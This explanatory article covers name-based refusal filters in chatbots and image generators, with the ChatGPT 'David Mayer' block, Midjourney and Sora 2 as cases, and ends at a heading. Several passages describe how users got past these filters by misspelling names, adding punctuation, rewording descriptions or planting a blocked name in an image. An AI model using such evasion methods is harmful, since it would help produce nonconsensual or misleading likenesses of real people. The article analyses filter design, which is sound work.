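# Name-based refusal rules in AI systems and the problem of spelling and transliteration variants

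## How a name-based refusal rule works and how its errors are counted

A name rule makes an AI system refuse a request, or cut off an answer, when a listed name appears in the text. Companies use such rules to keep a chatbot from making statements about a particular person, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT, to stop an image generator from depicting a politician, or to refuse questions that mention a dangerous chemical. A name rule is cheap and fast, and its maker can explain any refusal by pointing to the entry that caused it. But the rule only matches written names, while its maker wants to protect the person or guard the substance they refer to. A person or substance can have many written names and may share some of them with others.

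A name-based refusal rule, whether it covers a person or a substance, makes two kinds of error. It misses requests that use a variant (another written form of the name), and it refuses harmless requests that happen to contain the listed name, often because they concern a namesake (a different person with the same name). Any assessment of how well the rule handles variants has to count both errors, because the maker can easily catch more variants by accepting more refusals of harmless requests.

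### The parts of a name rule

A name-based refusal rule uses a blocklist, which is a list of names to look for. Software first converts the incoming text to a standard form, a step called normalisation, which may only involve putting everything in lower case. It then compares the text with the entries on the list and refuses the request if it finds a match.

Cloud providers sell ready-made filters of this kind. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry service enter each term either as an exact match or as a regular expression, a pattern that can cover several spellings at once, with at most 10,000 terms per list. Amazon Web Services' *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a similar filter that finds only exact matches and holds up to 10,000 items of at most three words each. These limits matter more for spelling variants than for names. With exact matches,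 a company that wanted to protect 1,000 people would have room for ten spellings of each, and somebody would have to think of all ten. A regular expression saves space but covers only the spellings its author foresaw.

Some of the tools ignore small differences in how a word is written. The keyword filter from ByteChef, a maker of workflow software, ignores capitalization by default. Google offers a setting that ignores accents, so a ban on "cafe" also blocks "café".

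The maker must also decide whether an entry can match inside a longer word. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* illustrates the choice with the banned phrase "Hello". A substring match rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld", while a whole-word match rejects only the first. Protect AI gives users of its LLM Guard tool the same choice, and its sample list of competitors' names includes "Citi". A substring rule that ignores capitals would match that name inside the word "cities". A whole-word rule avoids this error but misses the name when someone runs it together with the next word.

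A rule can check the user's request, the system's answer, or both. A second Google product, documented in Google's *Class GuardrailContentFilter*, has a separate list for each of these options. In Microsoft's service, a match in the request produces an error message and no answer, while a match in the answer cuts the text off at that point. Some products also allow responses other than refusal. AWS customers can choose only to record the match, and the ByteChef and Protect AI tools can replace the name with a placeholder.

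A rule that checks the model's answer may catch misspelled names that a rule checking the request would miss, because a language model usually replies with the standard spelling, whatever the user typed. It also affects users who never typed the name. If the rule blocks "Tchaikovsky", someone who asks who wrote *Swan Lake* would see the reply break off at the composer's name.

### One composer, many spellings

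The composer Pyotr Ilyich Tchaikovsky is a convenient, harmless example because his name has every kind of variant that causes problems for a name-based rule. Suppose the blocklist contains his full name in the usual English spelling.

| Kind of variant | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Pyotr Ilyich Tchaikovksy | Tolerance for a few wrong letters |
| Transliteration | Tschaikowski, Chaykovskiy, Čajkovskij | Tolerance in some cases, otherwise a list entry for each spelling |
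| Alias | Petya, the short form of Pyotr | A list entry, or knowledge of who is meant |
| Changed word order | Tchaikovsky, Pyotr Ilyich | Sorting the words before comparing them |
| Dropped part | Pyotr Tchaikovsky | A shorter list entry |

An exact comparison misses all of these. Banning "Tchaikovsky" alone seems the simplest fix and also handles word order, but it would refuse questions about Boris Tchaikovsky, a Soviet composer born roughly a century later, and the British fantasy writer Adrian Tchaikovsky.

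Aliases are the hardest of the five. *More than a Technical Problem*, an essay by OpenSanctions, which runs an open database of sanctioned people and companies, gives the invented example of an immigrant recorded as "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller". Comparing letters cannot match the first name to the last. OpenSanctions first tried to pick one true form of every name, but gave up and now treats an entity as having many equally valid names.

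### Why transliteration works against the rule twice

Transliteration means writing a name from one script in the letters of another. The composer Tchaikovsky's surname has one accepted spelling in Russian, Чайковский, but several in Latin letters, because there are many systems for converting Russian. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Transliteration Guidelines* shows the Russian phrase for "Fabergé eggs" as *yaytsa Faberzhe*, *jajca Faberže* and *âjca Faberže* under three recognised systems. Different authorities prefer different systems for the same language, and an authority may revise its own.

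Each language also has its own conventions for spelling foreign sounds, which adds more variants. Tchaikovsky is Tschaikowski in German, Ciajkovskij in Italian and Csajkovszkij in Hungarian. The English spelling came through French, which explains the T at the start. Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten, as OpenSanctions notes, so anyone writing a name in Latin letters has to supply them, and people choose different ones.

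Besides these misses, transliteration also produces false alarms, because it merges names that were distinct in the original script. The Unicode Consortium gives two examples of how letters merge. The Greek letter ψ becomes "ps", but so does the two-letter sequence πσ, and the common Hepburn system for Japanese writes two different characters as "ji". Nobody can recover the original from the Latin spelling alone in such cases.

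Several Chinese surnames, each with its own character, become "Li" in Latin letters, and more than 90 million people in China have the most common one. Conversely, the single surname 鄭 appears as Zheng, Cheng, Chang, Tay or Teh, depending on where the family comes from and which Chinese language it speaks. A blocklist entry for one Mr Zheng would need all of those spellings, and each added spelling would also match people with other surnames.

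### What Unicode's tables repair

Some variants look identical to a human reader. A computer can store "é" as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent, and an exact comparison treats the two as different. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms that remove such differences. One of them, NFC, makes the two versions of "é" identical. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces typographic variants with ordinary characters, so the joined "ﬁ" of some fonts becomes "f" and "i", and a superscript 5 becomes a plain 5. The document warns against applying NFKC blindly, because some of those distinctions carry meaning, as in mathematics.

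Every Unicode normalisation form leaves text made up only of basic unaccented Latin characters unchanged, so "Tchaikovsky" and "Chaikovsky" remain different. NFC and NFKC also do not turn "é" into "e". That takes a further step, in which software separates the accents from their letters and deletes them. "Čajkovskij" then becomes "Cajkovskij", which still differs from the entry on the list by several letters.

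Look-alike characters from different scripts need another table. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same but have different character codes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a "skeleton" for comparing such strings. To compute it, software separates accents from letters, removes characters that normally have no visible form, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alike group, and separates the accents again. Two strings with the same skeleton count as confusable. The document's example is "paypal" written once in Latin letters and once with Cyrillic ones mixed in.

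The table has about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the software blogger paultendo. For those 31 characters, the table and NFKC give different replacements, so when a system uses both, the order in which it applies them can change the result. Skeletons also cause false alarms. The Unicode Consortium concedes that the test is sometimes too inclusive, partly because if one string resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the test counts the first and third as confusable too.

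This repair helps a name rule only when a name looks the same as the spelling in the rule but uses different characters. It doesn't help when a Russian types Чайковский in ordinary Cyrillic, which looks nothing like the English spelling.

### Measuring how close two spellings are

The next step is to measure how similar two strings are instead of checking whether they are identical. The best-known measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The distance between "Tchaikovsky" and "Tschaikowski" is 3, because turning the first into the second requires inserting an "s", changing "v" to "w" and changing "y" to "i".

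Commercial tools already work this way. Guardrails AI (2024) offers a ban list that tolerates an edit distance of 1 by default, and in its own example the list catches the codename "athena" typed with spaces between the letters. That tolerance would catch "Chaikovsky", which lacks only the T, but not the German spelling. A fixed tolerance is also far looser for short names than for long ones. For example, "Li" is one edit away from the English words "hi", "lie" and "I".

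Jaro-Winkler similarity, which grew out of work at the US Census Bureau on matching records of the same person, gives a score between 0 and 1 that takes length into account. It first counts the matching letters, *m*. Two letters match if they are the same and stand at roughly the same place in both names; the permitted gap is half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. It then sets *t* to half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order. For names of length *a* and *b*, the Jaro score is

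(*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3

"Tchaikovsky" has 11 letters and "Tschaikowski" has 12. Nine letters match, all in the same order, so the score is (9/11 + 9/12 + 9/9) / 3, or 0.856. Winkler's addition raises the score when two names start with the same letters, on the reasoning that people seldom get the start of a name wrong. For each shared opening letter, up to four, it adds a tenth of the difference between the original score and 1. These names share only the opening T, which adds 0.014 and brings the score to 0.870.

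Now compare the same entry with four spellings, one of which belongs to somebody else. Chaikivskyi is the surname of a Ukrainian politician.

| Spelling compared with "Tchaikovsky" | Bearer | Edit distance | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaikovsky | The composer | 1 | 0.970 |
| Chaikivskyi | The politician | 3 | 0.879 |
| Tschaikowski | The composer, in German | 3 | 0.870 |
| Cajkovskij (accent removed) | The composer, in a scholarly system | 5 | 0.717 |

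The politician's name is as close to the list entry as the composer's German name is by edit distance, and slightly closer by Jaro-Winkler. No setting of either measure matches the German spelling without also matching the politician. These four strings were chosen to illustrate the problem, and most pairs of names are less difficult. Still, the difficulty comes from comparing letters rather than from a badly chosen formula, because the letters do not contain the information that Tschaikowski and Tchaikovsky are the same man.

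### Counting the errors

To turn a similarity score into a rule, the maker must pick a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Recall and precision measure how well the rule performs. Recall is the share of true cases that the system catches; the rest are misses. Precision is the share of its alerts that are true cases; the rest are false alarms. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

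Researchers often combine the two into a single figure, F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are. Take the four spellings above as a tiny test, with three true cases and one stranger:

| Threshold | Alerts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1, true | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 3, of which 2 true | 67% | 67% | 0.67 |
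| 0.70 | 4, of which 3 true | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |

The loosest threshold easily scores best on this test, but adopting it for that reason would be a mistake. Three quarters of the test consists of the composer's names, which make up almost none of a real chatbot's traffic.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 concern the protected person. Its detector has 95% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. It catches 95 of the 100 true cases, but it also flags about 1,000 of the remaining 999,900 requests. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 alerts are correct, so precision is just under 9% and F1 is 0.16. The rule refuses about ten legitimate requests for every request it correctly stops.

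In a test with 100 requests about the person and 100 about other things, the same detector would produce 95 true alerts and, on average, 0.1 false ones, for a precision of 99.9%. Precision is higher in this test only because the base rate, the share of true cases in the material, is higher. Accuracy is also misleading, since the detector handles 99.9% of the million requests correctly. To reach even 50% precision on those million requests, the maker would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 harmless requests. A precision figure is therefore a poor guide to how a deployed rule performs unless the test resembled the real mix of requests, and the false-alarm rate is often more useful.

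How many false matches are tolerable depends on what happens after an alert. In sanctions screening, banks check customers against lists of people they may not serve. According to OpenSanctions, the law requires banks to flag and investigate even vague matches, many of which turn out to be false. The bank can then consider other evidence it holds, such as a date of birth. A chatbot applying a name rule usually has only the text it is given, and it refuses immediately, without anyone investigating.

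Recall is harder to observe than precision. False alarms produce complaints, and a maker can count them by reading through the alerts, but missed cases don't appear in the alert log. To estimate recall, someone has to collect true cases in advance, including variants, and check how many the system catches. The estimate depends on which cases are collected, so a test made up of typing errors does not measure recall on transliterations.

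### Two levels of detection

The methods described so far are all forms of string-level detection, which compares characters or sounds. The sound-based methods convert each name to a code for its rough pronunciation and compare the codes. Concept-level detection uses a model's representation of what a text refers to or discusses. In principle it could identify Tschaikowski, Чайковский and "the man who wrote *Swan Lake*" as the same person, and distinguish him from the politician using the rest of the sentence. It could also separate requests that a name rule must treat alike. A pupil asking why a certain chemical is banned and a person asking how to make it may both spell the name correctly, but the AI's developer may well want to refuse only the second request.

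Providers sell both kinds, often side by side. Azure AI Content Safety, another Microsoft service, runs a customer's blocklist alongside AI classifiers for categories such as hate and violence. AWS has a concept-level filter for "denied topics", such as investment advice, which the customer defines in a sentence or two and the system judges in context. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells customers not to define a topic as questions containing a particular person's name, even though a filter that judges context might seem suited to protecting a person under any spelling. It directs them instead to the word filter, which matches exactly, or to a separate filter for personal information.

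## ChatGPT's block on the names of particular people

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When someone asked who David Mayer was, an answer began to appear and then vanished, leaving only the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Within days, users and journalists had found five more names that triggered the same behavior: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

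Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused trouble only in ChatGPT itself, not in OpenAI's test site for developers or its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses its models.

### The people behind the names

Brian Hood's case is the oldest. In 2023 ChatGPT listed Hood, an Australian mayor, among the people found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes, and he was never charged, according to Fortune (2023). He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when it reached Hood's name, apparently because OpenAI had blocked the name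 itself to keep the false statements from appearing.

Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, also complained publicly in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He told 404 Media, for *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer, had written online about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* interprets the block on his name as OpenAI's response to that request.

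Complaints about false statements explain only some of the blocked names. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who writes about the internet, said he had never asked for a block, and nobody has found a complaint by Faber, a television news anchor. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation, yet ChatGPT wrote his name normally. Ars Technica says it knows why the names are blocked, while Techdirt regards most of the explanations as speculation. The evidence supports Ars Technica on Hood, because the agreement and the block came close together, but Techdirt is right that the explanations for several other names are guesswork.

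OpenAI has explained only the David Mayer case. A spokesperson said that one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), the company added that the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy. By 3 December ChatGPT could write the name again. OpenAI did not say which David Mayer, if any, the tool was supposed to protect. Many users suspected it was David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had not requested the block. Others pointed to a theatre historian of that name who had died the year before.

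### How the block probably worked

OpenAI did not describe the filter in its statements, but the filter's behaviour suggests that it ran outside the language model and checked the model's answers for fixed strings of text.

The best evidence that the filter sat outside the model is that the API did not block these names. If OpenAI had trained its models not to write them, developers using the API would probably have seen refusals too. A hidden instruction to the model inside ChatGPT could also explain the difference, but a model following an instruction would normally decline in its own words, whereas ChatGPT's answers broke off partway with an error message. OpenAI also lifted the block on one name within days and left the others in place, which is easy to do with a list and hard to do by retraining.

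The fact that text vanished suggests that the filter checked the answer as the model produced it. 404 Media reported stronger evidence from a test in which a user typed "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The request did not contain the blocked name, but a correct answer would have, and ChatGPT stopped as before. OpenAI's statement fits this account, since it refers to the name appearing in responses. The filter may have checked requests as well. Users found that typing a blocked name anywhere ended the chat, but a reply usually repeats the name in the question, so a check on answers alone could have had the same result.

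The filter seems to have matched the text of a name without identifying the person. Ars Technica found that the names stopped ChatGPT in any context, which is consistent with a rule that doesn't distinguish between people with the same name. ChatGPT also answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally, which the Wall Street Journal took as a sign that the block had nothing to do with the banking heir. This is weak evidence, because a text match for "David Mayer" would let "David de Rothschild" through even if he were the man OpenAI meant to protect.

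### Which variants an answer check can catch

A simple text match is considerably harder to evade when it checks the model's answer rather than the user's request. A filter that looked for "David Mayer" in the request would have missed the name typed backwards, but the model restored the ordinary spelling in its answer, which gave the filter an exact match. The same should happen when a user misspells a name, uses a foreign transliteration or only describes the person, as long as the model replies with the full name in its usual form. In effect, the model normalises the name using knowledge that no table of characters contains.

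This protection fails when the variant stays in the answer. A model may copy the user's spelling or refer to someone by surname or job title alone. In a Russian or Arabic conversation, it will normally write the name in that language's script. A filter that looks for an exact match of the English name would miss all of these. A false accusation against "the mayor" can do as much damage as one that gives the full name, if readers know which mayor is meant. The "David de Rothschild" answers, where part of a name was dropped, are the only reported example of such a gap. The press tests involved only a handful of attempts, so the filter's recall is unknown.

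The API was a larger gap, because any application that used OpenAI's models directly could still produce a false story about Hood under his full, correctly spelled name. Better name matching inside ChatGPT would not have changed that.

### The cost to namesakes

OpenAI said the David Mayer block was a mistake, so every answer it stopped was a false alarm. Ars Technica guessed that hundreds or even thousands of people have the name, and gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that one user changed the name on their ChatGPT account to David Mayer and found that the chatbot would not acknowledge it. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that companies need a way to make shared names unique. A blocklist entry with only a first name and a surname lacks the details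 that would do this, such as a profession or a date of birth.

The theatre historian David Mayer had problems because of his name long before ChatGPT existed. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias, and for years the professor had trouble with travel, payments and academic correspondence, his family told The New York Times. The credit bureau TransUnion also wrongly flagged people because of their names.

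A name block can also harm the person it is supposed to protect, because it suppresses true statements along with false ones. ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery. Turley told The New York Times that it was "rather chilling" for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". For someone whose work depends on being found and read, the harm may outweigh the protection.

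### Planted names

A blocked name stops ChatGPT no matter who put it into the conversation. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, showed this with a picture of a mathematical equation that also contained "David Mayer" in barely legible lettering. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and an ordinary user would not have known why.

Goodside demonstrated the attack with an image, and Ars Technica predicted that website owners could likewise add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, had already warned that people could use such blocks as a weapon. If the filter checked only answers, a name planted on a page would stop ChatGPT only when it repeated the name. A short answer about something else on the page might never do so, but a request to summarise or translate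 the whole page would be more likely to trigger the block.

Matching more spelling variants would cause more unwanted refusals. Someone could plant any of the matched spellings in a web page to make ChatGPT stop responding. An unrelated person's similar name would also sometimes trigger the block, even on a page that nobody had tampered with.

### A block in place of a correction

A complaint about a wrong date of birth revealed OpenAI's reason for blocking names instead of correcting facts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to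 noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

What a language model has learned about Schrems is spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no single entry about him to correct. The training data is not organised by person either. In November 2024, a few weeks before the David Mayer story broke, OpenAI told another complainant that it had no index for finding the data about a particular individual, according to the *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) from the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, though this would not find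 everything about the person. It searched for the complainant's address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training.

An email address normally belongs to one person, so searching for it avoids the problem of namesakes. But most texts about a person do not include their email address, so the search will have low recall. OpenAI therefore faced a trade-off, before training as well as after it, between matching too many people by name and finding too few of the relevant texts by unique identifier.

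*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a legal article, discusses whether filters can satisfy a request for correction or deletion. It considers the case of Alexander Hanff, who demanded that OpenAI delete its GPT models because he thought filters were not enough. The article does not propose deleting the models in every case, but it argues that filtering prompts for his name "will not do", because a model picks each word at random from a probability distribution and nobody can predict every prompt that will lead to a statement about him. This is a good objection to filtering prompts, but a weaker one to filtering answers, although an answer filter still leaves the false information in the model.

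A company can add a private person to a blocklist only once it knows there is a problem, and by then the chatbot may have told others a false story about that person. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also acknowledges that newer versions of ChatGPT, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story.

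### What regulators and courts have said

The French privacy regulator, CNIL, prefers other remedies to name blocks. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) advises companies to correct the training data and retrain the model, unless the effort would be disproportionate. It suggests doing this periodically so that one round of training can deal with many requests. Because different people can share a name, it also recommends telling people what extra information would help to identify them. CNIL's final recommendations accept output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, but favour general rules against producing personal data over "blacklists" of people who have complained, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A general rule would cover people like Holmen before they complain, but it could also block many more harmless questions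 unless it can distinguish private individuals from public figures.

These are recommendations, and no European court has settled whether a name block is an adequate substitute for correction. Italy came closest. In 2023 its regulator ordered OpenAI to let people have false information about them changed, whether or not they used ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand*. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for GDPR violations, including a breach of the accuracy principle, according to Chiara (2025). The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 after considering only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. PPC Land explained that this ground was procedural.

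According to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* and its page on the Holmen case, both of noyb's complaints ended up with the Irish regulator and were still open in autumn 2026. Lawyers also disagree about the preliminary question of whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. Under CNIL's 2024 guidance, such a statement can be personal data even when it is completely false. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

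It is unclear whether ChatGPT still blocks the other five names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found them all blocked in December 2024, after OpenAI had fixed the David Mayer error. OpenAI told The New York Times that it does not comment on individual cases. An outsider who gets a normal answer today could not tell whether the company had removed the block or replaced the text match with a more selective rule.

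## Blocked celebrity and politician names in image and video generators

ChatGPT's name block could catch some misspelled requests because the chatbot tended to write the name back in its usual form. Image and video generators take a text request, or prompt, but their output normally contains no written name. If a variant passes the check on the prompt, a name rule has no other text to check.

### Microsoft Designer, January 2024

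In January 2024, nonconsensual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift, made with Microsoft's image generator Designer, spread widely on X. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*, Designer's filter did not catch misspellings of Swift's name or nicknames for her. The users also avoided explicit words. A filter that tolerated a few wrong letters would probably have caught some of the misspellings, but nicknames need their own entries in the list of blocked names.

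BNN Bloomberg reported that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that users of the forum 4chan had held daily competitions for weeks to find words that passed the filters of Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* names Bing Image Creator as another target. Such competitions make a filter's recall figure hard to interpret, because even if the filter catches 95% of a random sample of misspellings, people who share their discoveries need only one of the other 5%.

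Microsoft said it was investigating, that its rules prohibited such images, and that users who repeatedly tried to make them could lose access. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that the company had added protections to Designer within days. Microsoft's statement mentioned content filtering and abuse detection only in general terms, so it is unclear whether Designer had relied on a plain list of names, and whether Microsoft fixed it by adding more spellings or by using a different kind of check.

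### Midjourney, March to June 2024

*Fake Image Factories*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%, according to the newspaper Dawn.

Soon afterwards, Midjourney began to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, O'Brien (2024) reported on 13 March in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. According to O'Brien, chief executive David Holz described the block as temporary but did not say exactly what had changed. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, quotes Holz as saying he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech.

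The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (June 2024) describes a test of the block in which researchers asked Midjourney and ChatGPT for misleading images of six politicians: Biden, Trump, and four European leaders. Midjourney produced such an image in 40% of all tests and in 50% of those about Biden and Trump. ChatGPT did so in 3.3%. The researchers got past Midjourney's block by adding a punctuation mark to prompts it had previously refused, or by describing the politician's appearance without using a name.

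Midjourney had announced a block only for the two Americans, yet it failed in 50% of the tests on them and 40% overall, so its failure rate for the Europeans must have been below 40%. This doesn't mean the block backfired, because the researchers reworded prompts that Midjourney had refused, and the model had probably learned from far more photographs of American presidents than of, say, the Polish prime minister. The 50% figure depends on how persistent the testers were as well as on the quality of the filter, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary requests that would get through.

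Midjourney did not respond to a request for comment, Dawn reported, so outsiders have to infer how the filter worked. The effect of punctuation suggests that it compared characters, since one extra mark changes a string but hardly changes its meaning. Stripping punctuation before the comparison would easily close this gap, but it would not block the descriptions.

An experiment by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, also points to character matching. Kayser-Bril, in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, reports that Midjourney returned no image for any prompt containing "Trump", although many people share that surname, including the snooker player Judd Trump. Midjourney's filter thus made both kinds of error: it refused namesakes of the former president and let through pictures of him.

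AlgorithmWatch made 8,700 images with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, using four harmless prompts about German candidates for the European Parliament. The generators refused about 40 other requests (about 0.5%) without explanation, nearly all of them in German. The reason for this pattern is unknown, and Midjourney and OpenAI did not answer the group's questions.

Whether those 40 refusals were errors depends on the rule. If the filter is meant to stop deceptive images, refusing to show a candidate giving a speech is a false alarm. But in January 2024 OpenAI promised that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Under that rule the refusals would be correct, and the filter should also have blocked every recognisable picture of a candidate.

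### Sora 2, autumn 2025

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, in late September 2025. At first, copyright holders had to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. After users made large numbers of videos with famous cartoon characters, OpenAI began requiring permission in advance. Users then complained that they could no longer make videos of these characters or of some real people.

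When 404 Media tested the new restrictions, Sora 2 refused prompts that named a video game, a cartoon series and the political streamer Hasan Piker. It accepted rearranged forms of the game's title and Piker's name, and a description of the cartoon's characters without its title. The man in the video of Piker was not an exact likeness, but he had the same glasses and similar hair and voice. The rearranged names combined changed word order with misspelling, two of the classes from the Tchaikovsky example. A filter that only sorted the words would have missed them because some letters had moved too.

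OpenAI did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, and the outlet says it does not know exactly how the company moderates Sora 2. The refusal message mentioned only similarity to third-party content, which is consistent with either a list of names or a classifier that judges the whole prompt. 404 Media also came across many videos of dead musicians and athletes in the app's feed. The outlet thought the filters should probably have caught these videos, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the filters failed or the rules allowed those people.

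The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University got a much better result from Sora the same autumn, when it asked for pictures of well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Sora produced no video of a real person unless the request tagged that person's "cameo", a likeness that people record of themselves for others to use. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, still made deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release, using what CJR calls more sophisticated methods. The findings are compatible because straightforward requests test whether a filter recognises the names on its list, and a filter that does so can still miss variants.

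### Why the failure recurs

In all three cases, the model could still draw the person after the maker had blocked the name. An image generator learns from a huge number of captioned pictures to produce images that match a caption, so it comes to link a much-photographed person's name to their face. It also learns from them to link the face to other words, such as those for the person's job, party, clothes or hair colour.

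A slightly misspelled name can still produce the person's face, partly because web captions contain misspelled names and the model may have learned some variants directly. Models also usually split text into fragments shorter than a word, and a misspelled name often shares fragments with the correct one. If a description without a name fits one famous person much better than anyone else, the model tends to draw that person, because so many of the matching pictures in its training data show the same face. A blocklist catches only the wordings its author listed, so other spellings and descriptions can still produce the likeness.

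If this explanation is right, a name should have little effect when the model has not learned the person's face. The AlgorithmWatch experiment fits this. Few of its images seemed to show the actual candidate, and prompts about a candidate named Alexandra Geese sometimes produced geese. In the Tow Center's test, Grok and Meta AI both produced images meant to show Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but the images did not look like him. So a blocklist matters most for very famous people, whose faces are also the easiest to generate without using their names.

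A more thorough fix would be to remove the likeness from the model. 404 Media argues that OpenAI would have to remove the copyrighted material from Sora's training data and retrain the model, which would be extremely expensive and might leave a model that no longer worked well. Removing only one singer's pictures would do far less damage to the model than removing all copyrighted material, but the company would still have to find every picture of her, including those whose captions misspell her name or omit it. Searching the captions for her name would miss the same spelling variants that the filter misses.

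### Checking the finished image

Another option is to check the picture itself for the protected person's face. Face-recognition software can find each face, convert it into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar faces close together), and compare it with the embeddings of reference photographs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the picture. The check doesn't depend on how the user spelled the name or whether they included it, so it could have caught the images of Biden that the researchers obtained by describing him.

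| | Checking the prompt | Checking the finished image |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker needs | A list of names | Reference photographs of each person |
| When the check runs | Before the system spends anything on a picture | After the system has made the picture |
| Typical miss | A variant or a description | An approximate or stylised likeness |
| Typical false alarm | A namesake | A lookalike |

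The check still has a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a company protects 1,000 people, and its software wrongly matches an unrelated face to a given protected person once in a million comparisons. The software compares each new face with all 1,000 references, so it will wrongly flag about one face in 1,000. If users make a million harmless pictures with one face each, the company will refuse about 1,000 of them. Doubling the number of protected people roughly doubles the false alarms. A stricter matching threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real likenesses through.

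Sora's video of the streamer shows how hard it can be to choose the threshold. A viewer might have recognised him from his glasses, voice and surroundings even though the face was not quite right. Face matching could easily miss that video, and a system that also matched voices and settings would need more reference material and probably produce more false alarms. Cartoon characters need a different kind of image recognition. Identifying a face also does not establish whether the picture is harmful, since the same face can appear in a satirical drawing and in a fake arrest photograph.

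It is hard to tell from these cases how well detection after generation works in practice. 404 Media describes it as more expensive than blocking keywords but effective, without giving figures. Microsoft's statement on Designer included no recall or false-alarm rate for such a check. The main argument for checking the output is that it examines the image itself. A prompt filter that compares meaning instead of spelling, such as the research system Latent Guard, should catch more variants than a plain list, but it still has to predict from the words what the model will draw.

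### Removing the name instead of refusing

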